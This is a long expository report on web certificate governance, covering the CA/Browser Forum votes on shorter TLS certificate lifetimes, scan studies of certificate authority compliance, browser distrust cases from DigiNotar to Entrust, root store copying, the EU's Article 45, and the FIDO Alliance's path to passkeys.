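The limits of 200, 100 and 47 days follow the calendar. In Sectigo's *Root Causes 486* (2025), a podcast recorded after the vote, Tim Callan explained that 200 days allows a renewal every six months with a little to spare, 100 days allows one every three months, and 47 days allows one every month. An earlier draft set the last limit at 45 days. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, raised it so that authorities could issue 45-day certificates with some margin. Many sites renew when two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime has passed, which for a 45-day certificate is day 30.

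### How much a shorter lifetime helps

If a thief copies a website's private key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. This protects visitors only if their browsers detect the revocation. Wilson argued in the ballot that the services for checking a certificate's status were too unreliable. Queries slow down pages and can time out, and authorities do not always revoke certificates on time. The expiry date is part of the certificate, so a browser can check it without a query.

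If revocation fails, a thief can use a stolen key until the certificate expires. When the theft happens at a random time, half the certificate's lifetime remains on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and 23.5 days for a 47-day one, a reduction of 88%.

In practice the gain is somewhat smaller. If a site replaces a 45-day certificate on day 30, the old one stays valid for another 15 days. A key stolen at random during those 30 days is therefore useful to the thief for 30 days on average, not 22.5. The site must also generate a new key each time, because otherwise the stolen key will match the new certificate too. Shorter lifetimes do little against a thief who still has access to the server and can copy every new key.

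They also limit the damage when a certificate is no longer accurate, as when a domain name changes hands but its previous owner still holds a valid certificate for it. The 10-day limit on domain checks helps too, because it stops an authority from issuing a new certificate based on a check made months earlier.

### Objections about cost and outages

A company with 100 certificates has to replace about 100 a year if each lasts 398 days, and about 1,200 if it renews them every 30 days. If each replacement takes 15 minutes by hand, the work rises from 25 hours a year to about 300. One forgotten renewal can mean that visitors see a full-page warning instead of the website. With software that renews certificates automatically, renewing more often adds little work once the system is running, but someone has to install the software and make it work with old equipment.

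Members raised these problems early in the discussion. According to the CA/Browser Forum's (2025) minutes for 30 January, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA doubted whether authorities could repeat email or telephone checks every ten days. Nicol So of CommScope worried about the burden on website owners, and Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon replied that automation was possible. Two weeks later, according to further minutes from the CA/Browser Forum (2025), Tadahiko Ito agreed with shorter lifetimes but worried about Japanese customers and about forcing people to automate. Scott Rea of eMudhra, which later voted yes, fully supported automation and had doubts only about the last step, to 47 days.

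All of the five abstainers except Entrust gave their reasons in the voting thread. SECOM, a Japanese authority, supported shorter lifetimes in the long term, but had no answer for customers who might ask why the limit should be 47 days rather than 90. TWCA of Taiwan considered the cut from 100 days to 47 too drastic. It argued that nobody could show users how great the risk would be at 100 days, and that some sites might give up encryption altogether if they could not automate. It pointed out that browsers show a small warning for an unencrypted site, but cover the whole page when a certificate has expired. Japan Registry Services was not sure that website owners could keep to the timetable. IdenTrust accepted the change for certificates that show only control of a domain name, but doubted its value for those that also identify the business behind a site.

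Helme, a security trainer who has long campaigned for shorter certificate lifetimes, answered these objections after the vote. He argued that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days, so a site that can manage 90 should be able to manage 47. Callan made the same point about 100 days. Helme also dismissed the idea that sites would abandon encryption, though neither he nor TWCA offered any data. In reply to IdenTrust, he suggested that if certificates naming a business take too much manual work to renew, that is another reason not to use them.

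The argument that 90-day and 47-day certificates require the same preparation is convincing for a site whose renewals are fully automatic. It's weaker for a company that has automated most of its servers but still updates a few old devices by hand, because the work on those devices doubles. The ballot gives such companies time to adapt by phasing in the change over several years. Wilson acknowledged that no one could foresee every effect, and he spread out the steps so that the Forum could change course if necessary.

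### Why nobody voted no

The terms changed more between SC22 and SC-081v3 than the argument did. SC22 would have taken effect seven months after its vote, while the last step of SC-081v3 comes almost four years after its vote. Callan called an extra year before that last step the biggest concession in the ballot. Wilson wrote in the ballot that the value of the change "remains largely the same" as in SC22, though he also cited newer research on outdated certificates. The supporters' argument may also help explain the result, since SECOM, TWCA and Japan Registry Services all accepted that shorter lifetimes had value, although they abstained.

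Better automation probably also helped by making the rule easier to live with, though many customers were still not ready for it. In 2025, Ponds-White argued that automation was possible, and both SECOM and Japan Registry Services described it as inevitable. But there is no 2025 survey to compare with DigiCert's 70%, and Helme thought that adoption had not been going well enough.

Some authorities also stood to make money. In its press release *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025), Sectigo describes itself as a leader in automated certificate management, which customers need more if they have to renew every month. Shorter lifetimes don't have to reduce sales, either. SSL.com told its customers that their annual service term and billing would stay the same. But Sectigo had already voted for SC22 in 2019, when most of its rivals voted against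 it. Commercial gain may explain why Sectigo endorsed the 2025 ballot, but not why the opposition disappeared.

A better explanation for this is that members expected browser makers to act anyway. Apple had done so in 2020, and Google had publicly kept open the option of imposing its 90-day limit through a policy update. Callan said that "a lot of us were concerned" about going through a similar process again, and that he wanted a rule the industry could agree on. His company endorsed the ballot, so his remarks are direct evidence that members had the precedent in mind. He also hoped that governments would not legislate if the industry made such changes itself.

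This explanation also has a weakness, because authorities could have voted no in the hope of settling at 90 days. Google had announced that limit, and SECOM and TWCA objected to the part of the cut that went below about 90 days. But Apple, which proposed the 47-day limit, had already shown that it would act alone. An authority that helped defeat the ballot risked getting the same limit on a less generous timetable. Apple seems to have wanted the Forum's agreement enough to wait an extra year for the last step. This resembles the committee models in which the committee gives way sooner because a platform owner can bypass it.

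The electorate had also changed. Of the 25 issuers that voted yes in 2025, 11 do not appear under those names in the 2019 roll call. They include DigiCert, which had polled its customers about SC22 but did not vote on it. Of the other 14, seven had supported SC22, six had opposed it, and HARICA had abstained. Comparing the totals therefore exaggerates how many issuers changed their minds. Still, none of the nine SC22 opponents that took part in both ballots voted no again. Six voted yes and three abstained.

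These causes probably worked together. Authorities expected Apple or Google to act, so they had little to gain by voting no. The slower timetable and better tools made it easier for many of them to vote yes. The roll call alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### How a patent claim cancels a vote

A ballot that wins its vote can still fail in the patent review. If following the new rule would require other firms to use a member's patent, that member can file an exclusion notice during the review to keep the patent out of the Forum's licensing terms. The review of SC-081v3 ran from 13 April to 13 May 2025.

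The Forum had a dispute of this kind in 2016 and 2017, over patent claims on the methods certificate authorities use to check who controls a domain name. In January 2017, members added a detailed procedure to the bylaws. Certificate authorities approved it by 17 votes to none and browser makers by two to none, according to the Forum's *Ballot 183*.

Under this procedure, if members pass a list of checking methods and a member then files an exclusion notice on one of the methods, the vote is automatically void, however large the majority. A patent advisory group studies the claim and reports to the members. The proposer and endorsers can then put the same list to a second vote, whose result is final. Or they can change the text, perhaps by removing the disputed method, and start a new ballot. If they keep the method, authorities that use it may have to deal with the patent's owner.

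A single patent holder can therefore delay a rule that would otherwise take 11 no votes to stop, but it cannot block the rule for good if the other members are willing to vote again. Callan could recall only one such claim in the Forum's history, and he could not imagine anyone owning the idea of shorter-lived certificates. Members still thought the intellectual property rules needed attention. In May 2024, 21 issuers and three consumers voted to set up a subcommittee on intellectual property, and none voted against it (Zacharopoulos, 2024, *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022*).

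### Ballots since late 2025

In October 2025 the Forum also voted to shorten the lifetime of code-signing certificates, which software makers use to show who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut their maximum lifetime from 39 months to 460 days, starting 1 March 2026. Seven issuers voted yes, none voted no and two abstained. Microsoft proposed the ballot and was the only Certificate Consumer to vote on it. No member filed an exclusion notice, and the Forum adopted the rule on 17 November.

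This ballot could not have passed without Microsoft's vote, since no other consumer took part. The Forum gave the quorum as 11 and marked it as met, but its list contains only ten votes. The bylaws require 50% plus one of the consumers' votes, which would literally be one and a half votes when only one was cast, so the Forum evidently treats the phrase as a simple majority.

Other recent ballots passed without opposition. In November 2025, Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC086v3* that issuers had voted 26 to none, and consumers three to none, to phase out certificates for domain names used to look up internet addresses in reverse. The four authorities that had explained their abstentions in April all voted yes. In January 2026, issuers again voted 26 to none, this time to end the last permitted uses of SHA-1, an outdated method of preparing data for signing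 (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*).

More technical changes followed. SC098, published in June 2026, covers instructions that domain owners can publish to restrict how authorities issue certificates for their names. SC100, published in September, tidied up the rules on DNSSEC, a system for authenticating the internet's directory of names. In November the Forum also removed a requirement from its rules for email certificates, which was to log the version number of each checking method. The change followed ballot SC-099 on website certificates. In its summary of the change, the Forum called the requirement unclear and impossible to enforce.

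### Limits of the voting record

These results may overstate how often members of the CA/Browser Forum agree, because a proposer who expects to lose has little reason to call a vote and can instead revise the text or let it lapse. SC22 is informative partly because Google pressed ahead with it despite strong opposition. A roll call also records only the final version of a proposal, so it doesn't show that the 47-day limit began as 45 days, or that the last step once had an earlier date.

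Certificate authorities also vote in public, in front of the companies that decide whether browsers will trust them, so some may vote yes to stay on good terms with a root program. Dissent was possible, since four authorities opposed SC31 when every browser maker that took a position supported it, but the record doesn't show how many others had objections they didn't voice.

The totals also don't reflect how much of the web each side serves, since an authority that serves millions of websites has one vote, the same as a small national one. Let's Encrypt, which endorsed SC22, did not vote on SC-081v3. Website owners do much of the work of renewing certificates but have no vote in that role.

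Members' statements sometimes give more information about their views than their votes do. HARICA voted for SC-081v3 because it was optimistic about the timetable and expected members to adjust it if the evidence required. Japan Registry Services supported the same goal and also wanted further discussion of the timetable if necessary, but it abstained because it was less sure that website owners would be ready in time.

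## Whether certificate authorities comply: internet scans and case reports

Outsiders can check much of a certificate authority's compliance with the rules, because a website sends its certificate to anyone who connects. Scans of these certificates suggest that badly formed ones became rare within a few years of the Baseline Requirements taking effect. But scans can't show whether an authority checked its applicants properly or how it behaved after a mistake. When browser makers have stopped trusting an authority, it has usually been over failings of this kind.

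### How outsiders watch an authority

An independent auditor examines each certificate authority every year. The Baseline Requirements call for this, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), and root programs require it too. The CA/Browser Forum recognises two audit frameworks, WebTrust and one from the European standards body ETSI. In *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), Mozilla explains its new policy, which adds a report on the authority's controls, how the auditor tested them and where they fell short. Mozilla expects to read these reports only when it has a reason, such as an incident.

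Certificate Transparency continuously records certificates in public logs. Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a draft to the logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the draft, and the authority includes these promises in the final certificate. Chrome has required them in new certificates since 30 April 2018, according to APNIC's *Analyzing the certificate ecosystem using CT logs* (2018). The browser checks for them on every visit, so it detects an omission immediately. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that 16 authorities made mistakes when switching to new logs, and that some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates.

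A dishonest log could sign a promise to include a certificate and then leave it out, so browsers have good reason to want promises from more than one log. Browser makers, not the Forum, require logging. Chrome already refused unlogged certificates, but authorities could still issue them for use in other software. According to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, Google's policy has also required authorities to log every certificate since 15 June 2026.

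Since March 2025, the Forum has required certificate authorities to use linters, programs that compare the contents of a certificate with the written rules. A participant quoted in *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion*, a summary of a Mozilla meeting, cited this change from recommendation to requirement as a model for other guidance.

When an authority breaks a rule, root programs expect it to publish an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone may open a case, according to Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard*. Authorities must also follow their own published practices. For example, Microsoft PKI Services (2025), Microsoft's certificate authority, reported 784 certificates that lacked a field because its own practice statement required the field, although the Baseline Requirements make it optional.

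The Forum doesn't decide whether anyone has broken its rules. Gable gave this as his reason for using Mozilla's mailing list to ask about three incident reports in February 2026, in *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version* (Gable, 2026).

### What the scans found

The first large study, *Web PKI* (Delignat-Lavaud, Abadi and colleagues, 2014), compared certificates from the year before the Baseline Requirements took effect on 1 July 2012 with those from the year after. The researchers connected to addresses across the internet and to the million most popular websites, and collected 809,425 publicly trusted certificates from the first year and 670,603 from the second. They checked each certificate, and the chain above it, against the rules.

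Only 0.39% met every rule in the first year and 0.73% in the second. These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because one fault anywhere in the chain meant failure and many root certificates were much older than the rules. The figures for individual faults are more informative.

| Fault | Year before the rules | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site's names missing from the required field | 28.1% | 6.5% |
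| No statement of the authority's policy | 27.8% | 1.75% |
| No address for checking revocation online | 21% | 1.3% |

The study has no comparison group because the rules applied to every authority at once, and the DigiNotar breach may have made authorities more careful anyway. But general caution would hardly explain why so many of them started filling in the same fields within a year. They also kept issuing certificates for names that exist only inside an organisation's own network, a bad practice that the Forum permitted until October 2016. The share of these certificates, which prove nothing about who holds them, barely changed from about 5%.

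Some malformed certificates are dangerous. In 2010 and 2011, an authority under the South Korean government's root gave schools, universities and other organisations at least 1,580 certificates that wrongly marked the holder as a certificate authority. A school could in principle have signed a certificate for any website. A limit in the issuing authority's own certificate should have prevented this, but Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues found that some software ignored such limits.

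Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*. They wrote ZLint, a linter with 220 checks, and ran it on 240 million trusted certificates. It tested each certificate only against rules in force when the authority issued it. The share with errors fell from 12.4% of certificates issued in 2012 to 0.02% of those issued in 2017.

The error rate fell partly because authorities issued more certificates. The number of faulty certificates dropped from 287,454 in 2012 to 23,207 in 2017, while the total rose from 2.3 million to 102 million. If authorities had issued as many faulty certificates in 2017 as in 2012, the larger total would still have brought the rate down to about 0.28%. A few large authorities that rarely make mistakes issued many of the certificates. Let's Encrypt, the largest, had 13 faulty certificates out of 37 million.

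Small authorities did far worse. Nearly half of the organisations in the study got at least a tenth of their certificates wrong, and most of those organisations had issued fewer than 1,000. Eighteen got every certificate wrong, usually by repeating the same mistake. For example, all 968 certificates from the food company Nestlé lacked a policy statement. Although a small authority's root is as powerful as a large one's, an ordinary user would seldom have come across these certificates.

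Linters can be wrong too. An early version of *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* reported high error rates for seven authorities because of two software bugs, and an erratum corrected those rates.

The largest recent scan covered a more difficult group, certificates that contain accented letters, non-Latin scripts or other international text. In *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extracted 34.8 million of them from public logs. They used a language model to turn the standards into 95 rules and reviewed the rules by hand. More than half of the rules were new to such studies. They found faults in 249,281 certificates, or 0.72%. Publicly trusted authorities had issued 65% of these.

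The rate is much higher than the 0.02% for 2017, but the two aren't comparable because international text is harder to encode correctly, the rules were different, and the sample went back many years. Authorities issued fewer than 14,000 of the faulty certificates in 2024 and 2025. About 7,000 of those came from Let's Encrypt, which issues so many certificates that its overall error rate in this sample was only 0.06%.

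Incident reports suggest that certificate authorities now have more trouble with procedures than with filling in certificate fields correctly. In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Wilson (2026) used AI to help analyse 141 reports for Mozilla. He traced most of the problems to how authorities prepare and publish compliance information, and to rules they had not fully built into their automated systems. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* (2026), a post on the industry blog Unmitigated Risk, describes the same trend in a database of 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Governance failures, such as missed disclosure deadlines, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

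The database also records who found the problems. Root programs found 52%, outsiders using automated tools found 14%, and the authorities themselves found only 9%. The authorities' share is poor given that they have the best view of their own systems, though the three figures leave a quarter of the incidents unaccounted for.

### What a well-formed certificate can hide

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a linter, which can detect a name in the wrong field, can't detect whether the authority checked who controls that name. The false google.com certificate from DigiNotar could have had every field filled in correctly. Public logs help only if someone who knows who the rightful owner is looks at the entry, and Cloudflare overlooked Fina's unauthorised certificates for more than a year.

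A scan could have found the weak eMudhra keys if its designer had thought to try very small numbers, but nobody reported them to the root programs for eighteen months. A low error rate therefore shows only that authorities pass the tests people have thought of so far.

### Distrust from DigiNotar to Symantec

Browser makers have withdrawn trust from an authority in a major case every 1.23 years on average, by the count of Unmitigated Risk (2024).

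Browser makers moved fastest against DigiNotar. According to the dates reconstructed in *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021), Mozilla sent out an update removing DigiNotar on 29 August 2011, the day after the false google.com certificate became public. Microsoft acted at about the same time and Apple on 9 September. The removal affected old certificates as well as new ones, so DigiNotar's customers, including Dutch government bodies, had to replace theirs in a hurry.

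In later cases, root programs tried to spare websites that had done nothing wrong. In March 2015 Google discovered false certificates for several of its domains. Langley's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2015) traced them to MCS Holdings, a company that had received an intermediate certificate from CNNIC, China's internet registry. Browser makers blocked the intermediate at once but disagreed about CNNIC itself. Mozilla continued to accept CNNIC certificates issued before 1 April 2015. Apple removed the root but still accepted 1,429 listed certificates. Microsoft trusted CNNIC's roots until 2020.

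The next year, Mozilla found that WoSign, another Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get around a deadline and had secretly bought a rival, StartCom. Mozilla and Google partly distrusted both companies in late 2016, and Mozilla removed their roots in 2017.

Symantec was a harder problem because it was one of the largest authorities in the world. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec described them as tests. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, nearly two years before it required the same of all authorities. In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec had also failed to supervise outside companies that checked applicants on its behalf, and announced that it would stop trusting Symantec's certificates in phases.

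In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it stopped accepting the rest. Firefox also phased them out. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017, and DigiCert issued replacements to Symantec's customers.

Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the public disclosure, but kept some trust in Symantec for three years. This fits the prediction that they would hesitate to punish an authority that many websites depend on. However, they also had more time to plan Symantec's removal, because its problem was poor supervision, whereas an intruder had controlled DigiNotar's servers.

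### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and the cases of 2026

Entrust lost browsers' trust largely because of how it handled its mistakes. It had issued more than 26,000 premium certificates with an error and was slow to revoke them, according to daily.dev's *WebPKI and You*. In May 2024 Mozilla published a list of Entrust's recent incidents. *Mozilla Entrust issues*, a commentary on that list, accused Entrust of gross negligence but argued that its record was not yet as bad as those of authorities distrusted in the past, and that root programs had milder options.

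Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date, which it eventually set at 11 November. Mozilla set its own cut-off at the end of November. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so customers had time to find another supplier. Sectigo bought Entrust's public certificate business in early 2025.

On 30 May 2025, the Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) announced a similar step against two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome would by default reject certificates they issued after 31 July. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* reports that Google cited patterns of behaviour over the previous year that had reduced its confidence, rather than a single breach. The effect on customers was the same as with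 Entrust.

In 2026 Google also removed roots for reasons other than misconduct. Its policy requires roots in Chrome's list to serve only website certificates. On 10 July Google told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that several intermediates under its root broke this rule, and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional (2026) said it would not seek an exemption and would ask browsers to remove the root. Google removed three DigiCert roots from Chrome's list on 1 July under the same rule, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), but DigiCert could move its customers to its other roots.

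Some root removals are routine. Under the schedule in Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a root loses Mozilla's trust for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Counting every removed root as a punishment would make authorities look much less compliant than they are.

Root programs decided all of these cases, as they did when they blocked eMudhra's eight intermediates in October 2026. The CA/Browser Forum didn't even take away Entrust's vote. Five months after Chrome's cut-off, Entrust was still a member and abstained in the vote on the 47-day limit.

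The Forum also sets requirements for email certificates, but there is no public log of these certificates and no central enforcement. DigiCert (2025) says that many authorities have not fully changed their procedures, and that some email programs still accept certificates that clearly violate the rules. DigiCert sells these certificates and gives no error rates, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, it is what one would expect if compliance with the website rules depends on browser enforcement.

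### Where scans and cases disagree

Kumar and colleagues tested whether authorities with high error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust. Among the 16 organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, error rates and loss of trust were strongly correlated (0.71). But the organisations that lost trust belonged to only two companies, Symantec and WoSign, and grouping the organisations by owner reduced the correlation to 0.58.

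Across authorities of all sizes, the scan found no correlation between certificate errors and punishment by browser makers. Dozens of small authorities made errors in nearly every certificate they issued, yet browsers continued to trust them, and people on Mozilla's mailing list seldom discussed them. The scan suggests that some small authorities escape punishment because few people notice them, even though browser makers may find small authorities easier to punish.

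The case reports cover failings that a linter cannot detect. By Unmitigated Risk's count, 14 of the 16 distrust events in its database involved failures in how authorities ran their compliance work. The median time from an authority's first recorded incident to its distrust was 3.2 years. These figures describe only authorities that lost trust, so they aren't enough to support the blog's conclusion that distrust is largely predictable. Predicting distrust would also require knowing how many authorities had equally bad records but remained trusted.

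Published cases also over-represent failure, because an authority that follows the rules for ten years generates no incident reports, but the database leaves out problems that nobody disclosed. Zhang and colleagues found 87 owners of trusted authorities in their sample, so one major distrust every 1.23 years means that roughly one owner in a hundred is distrusted each year. Calculating the chance that a careless authority gets caught would also require knowing how many are careless.

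### Authorities that delay revocation

The Baseline Requirements give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate with a serious fault and five days to revoke most other faulty certificates. Revocation protects the public, but the authority's customer has to install a new certificate in time or risk an outage. An authority that delays revocation can keep its customers happy, while a rival that follows the rule may lose some. The authority that delays free-rides on the reputation for reliability that the others maintain.

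In 2024, DigiCert had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates because of a faulty check on who controlled the domain names. Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance* reports that an outsider found the problem. DigiCert planned to revoke all the certificates within 24 hours, then added a five-day delay. One customer sought a temporary restraining order in court.

Tim Callan, chief compliance officer at DigiCert's rival Sectigo, joined the criticism in comments on DigiCert's public incident report. DigiCert's lawyers then wrote to Sectigo that they expected his statements to stop. Sectigo's general counsel, Holland, published the letter on Mozilla's tracker, in *DigiCert*. Competitors make good inspectors because they understand the work and have a reason to look closely, but their complaints need checking because they gain if the other firm's customers leave.

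Some delays can be justified. Entrust's 26,000 certificates lacked a link to a policy document, which put no visitor at risk, while replacing them all in five days would have caused real disruption. But if each authority may decide which rules are important, the careful ones do work that the others avoid. Replacing certificates on time after a harmless fault also lets an authority practise for a dangerous one, such as a stolen key, when it may have only a day to act.

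Root programs have tolerated late revocation when an authority was open about it. In 2019 a bug in widely used software forced Apple, Google and GoDaddy to replace certificates. All three revoked some of them late, but none lost browsers' trust. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* defends this outcome on the grounds that the three were open about the problem and had no history of systemic failures. The expected penalty therefore seems small for a single delay and serious only for a long series of them, so an authority might reasonably risk the first few.

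### Software that copies another's list

Vetting authorities takes a lot of work, and many software makers avoid it by copying someone else's list of trusted roots. Ma and colleagues collected 619 versions of the lists used by ten operating systems and software libraries. They also traced the source of the list used by each of the 200 most common browsers and other programs in a sample of web traffic. The source was Mozilla for 34% of them, Apple for 23% and Microsoft for 20%. Every copied list in the study came from Mozilla's, including those of Android, Node.js and several versions of Linux.

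Copying Mozilla's list of trusted authorities does Mozilla little harm, and a small software project would probably do worse if it vetted authorities itself. The main risk is to the copier's users, because the copies are often out of date. Ma and colleagues measured how long each copy kept two authorities after Mozilla had removed them.

| Days after Mozilla's removal | CNNIC (removed 2017) | Certinomis (removed 2019) |
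| --- | --- | --- |
| Android | 131 | 430 |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 256 | 332 |
| Node.js | 271 | 109 |
| Amazon Linux | 571 | 630 |

These dates are approximate because the researchers often had to infer them from software releases. They still show delays of months, during which an attacker with a false certificate could have deceived programs that relied on the old list.

The copies also can't reproduce a gradual penalty, because a simple list of roots can only include an authority or leave it out. In 2020, Mozilla set a cut-off date for twelve Symantec roots and rejected certificates issued after it. Debian removed eleven of them completely, but so many programs broke that Debian restored the roots, which meant trusting Symantec's new certificates as well. *No Root Store Left Behind* proposes attaching a small program to each root that specifies its limits, so that systems copying Mozilla's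 list could apply the same restrictions.

Mozilla warns software makers who copy its list of trusted certificate authorities that it doesn't take their needs into account and that they should follow its decisions closely. It can't make them do so. A gatekeeper can discipline an authority that breaks the rules, but nobody has similar power over software makers who use Mozilla's work without contributing to it.

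Microsoft vets authorities itself but seems to contribute little to the shared public review. It trusts 346 roots, more than any other root program, yet Unmitigated Risk found no comment from it on any of the 1,690 incidents. It may question authorities in private. If so, the other root programs can't use what it learns, while Microsoft can read everything Google and Mozilla publish.

### Browser makers as judges and the EU's Article 45

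Google, Apple and Microsoft judge other certificate authorities by standards they write themselves. All three also issue certificates, and Google's authority competes with the others for customers. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), an authority must offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it. The root program has no independent body to which an authority can appeal Google's assessment. Trey Ford, a security executive quoted in Information Security Buzz, contrasted the 2025 announcement about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock with Mozilla's detailed explanation in Entrust's case.

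The companies that decide which authorities to trust also disagree. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2021), in *Certificate Root Stores*, found striking differences between the policies of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Ma and colleagues found 30 roots that only Microsoft trusted, and the owners of 11 of them had applied to Mozilla without success. This disagreement gives only a little protection against one biased company, because an authority that loses Chrome's trust loses most of its market even if Microsoft still accepts it.

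The European Union responded by putting some of these decisions under legal control. Article 45 of its digital identity regulation, revised in 2024, requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that EU governments have approved, and to display the owner's identity. Under Article 45a, a browser maker may take measures against such a certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, and it must report its reasons in writing to the European Commission and the national supervisor. The supervisor investigates, and if it leaves the authority's approval in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

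This gives an authority the outside review that root programs lack. Before the EU adopted the text, Mozilla and other technology companies objected that it would make browsers trust an authority for political reasons and slow them down when they needed to remove one. A government that controlled an approved authority might also use it to intercept web traffic. The final text partly meets these objections. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they check domain names and encrypt connections, so they might display the identity in an approved certificate without relying on that certificate to secure the connection.

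Fina's false certificates for Cloudflare's address support the browser makers' side. Microsoft was the only one of the four browser makers to trust Fina, and Unmitigated Risk warned that European rules could make such trust mandatory for every browser. The Netlock case may show how browser makers' decisions and European rules will interact. When Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Netlock, a European authority, it described the company's conduct as a "loss of integrity", the words Article 45a uses for a permitted exception. That may be a coincidence, but a browser maker that expected a European supervisor to review its decision would have good reason to use those words.

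## How the FIDO Alliance got from security keys to passkeys

Nobody can force a website to accept passkeys the way browser makers can force a certificate authority to follow a rule, so the FIDO Alliance had to offer websites and their users something they would choose over a password. Its members had worked out most of the cryptography by 2014, but they needed another eight years to deal with the problem of users losing their phones.

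### Creating and using a passkey

Browsers and websites handle passkeys according to WebAuthn, a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards. The latest edition of WebAuthn is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). In WebAuthn, the device or program that holds the private keys is called an authenticator. It can be a phone, a chip in a laptop, a USB security key or a password manager.

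Suppose Ana has an account at example.com and wants to add a passkey. The site's server sends her browser a long random number called a challenge, along with the site's domain name, an identifier for her account and a list of the signature methods it accepts. The browser checks that the page belongs to that domain and passes the request to an authenticator, in this case her phone. Ana unlocks it with her fingerprint. The phone generates a key pair for example.com, keeps the private key, and sends back the public key and an identifier for the pair. The server stores these with her account. The phone may also send an attestation, a signed statement of its make and model.

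When Ana next signs in, the server sends a new challenge, which in the W3C's sample code is 32 random bytes. The phone finds the key for example.com and, once Ana has unlocked it, signs a message that includes the challenge and the address of the page. The server checks the signature against her public key. A random challenge of that length will practically never repeat, so someone who recorded yesterday's signed message can't reuse it today. Ana's fingerprint stays on the phone. Each site gets a different public key, and no site can find out whether she has passkeys anywhere else.

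### What a fake site can and cannot get

Now suppose Ana follows a link to a copy of the site at examp1e.com, with a 1 in place of the l. The attacker behind it starts signing in to the real site as Ana and passes its challenge on to her. This relay works against passwords and codes sent by text message, because Ana can type them into any page. With a passkey, her browser looks for keys that belong to examp1e.com and finds none. If the fake page requests the example.com passkey by name, the browser blocks the request because the page's address doesn't match. Even if a bug let the request through, the signed answer would contain the wrong address, and the real server would reject it. The attacker could persuade Ana to create a new passkey for the fake site, but would get only a public key that is useless anywhere else.

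This protection relies on certificates, which the browser uses to check that an address is genuine. An attacker who had a false certificate for example.com and controlled Ana's connection could appear at the right address and relay the challenge successfully. A careless certificate authority can therefore undermine passkeys too. Malicious software on Ana's computer could also wait until she has signed in and then use her account.

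If example.com still accepts Ana's password, the fake page can also simply ignore the passkey and ask for the password. A site gets the full benefit of passkeys only when it stops accepting passwords, and it can't do that until people who lose a device have another safe way back in.

### Two designs in one alliance

By the FIDO Alliance's account, Michael Barrett of PayPal was intrigued by a proposal for fingerprint sign-in but insisted on an industry standard that several vendors could support. In response, Ramesh Kesanupalli of the sensor maker Validity approached rival sensor companies and device makers. They decided to use the fingerprint only to unlock a key on the device, so websites would never have to handle fingerprints. This work led to the Universal Authentication Framework (UAF), which let users sign in without a password.

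Google and the chip maker NXP joined the board in the spring of 2013, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance boasts new members, additions to Board of Directors*. Yubico, which makes security keys, had a board seat by that October, when the FIDO Alliance (2013) announced that it had passed 50 members. These companies favoured a different design, Universal 2nd Factor (U2F), in which the user types a password and then touches a small USB key. U2F added a step to the password rather than replacing it, although Yubico's *What is the FIDO Alliance?* calls it the first passwordless protocol. A key that supports only U2F can't store an account identifier, so the site has to identify the user before it can use the key.

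In the committee models, firms with rival designs hold out until one gives way. The FIDO Alliance avoided that contest by publishing both designs in December 2014. But this left websites to choose between two incompatible systems, which the alliance had set out to prevent.

Each design also had its own obstacles. UAF depended on device makers and app developers to build it in, and websites had no standard way to use it in an ordinary browser. U2F required people to buy a key, which few would do for a shopping account, and at first only Chrome supported it. Large websites could offer it to their more careful users, as Facebook did in January 2017, but it wasn't going to replace passwords for everyone else.

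### Getting into every browser

The FIDO Alliance needed browser makers to build its technology into their browsers, so it took the website side of its work to the W3C, where those companies already wrote standards together. Yubico dates this step to 2016. The combined project, called FIDO2, includes WebAuthn, which specifies how a website and a browser communicate, and a companion FIDO specification for how the browser communicates with a separate device such as a security key. WebAuthn's past and present editors include people from PayPal and Nok Nok Labs, on the UAF side, and from Google and Yubico, on the U2F side.

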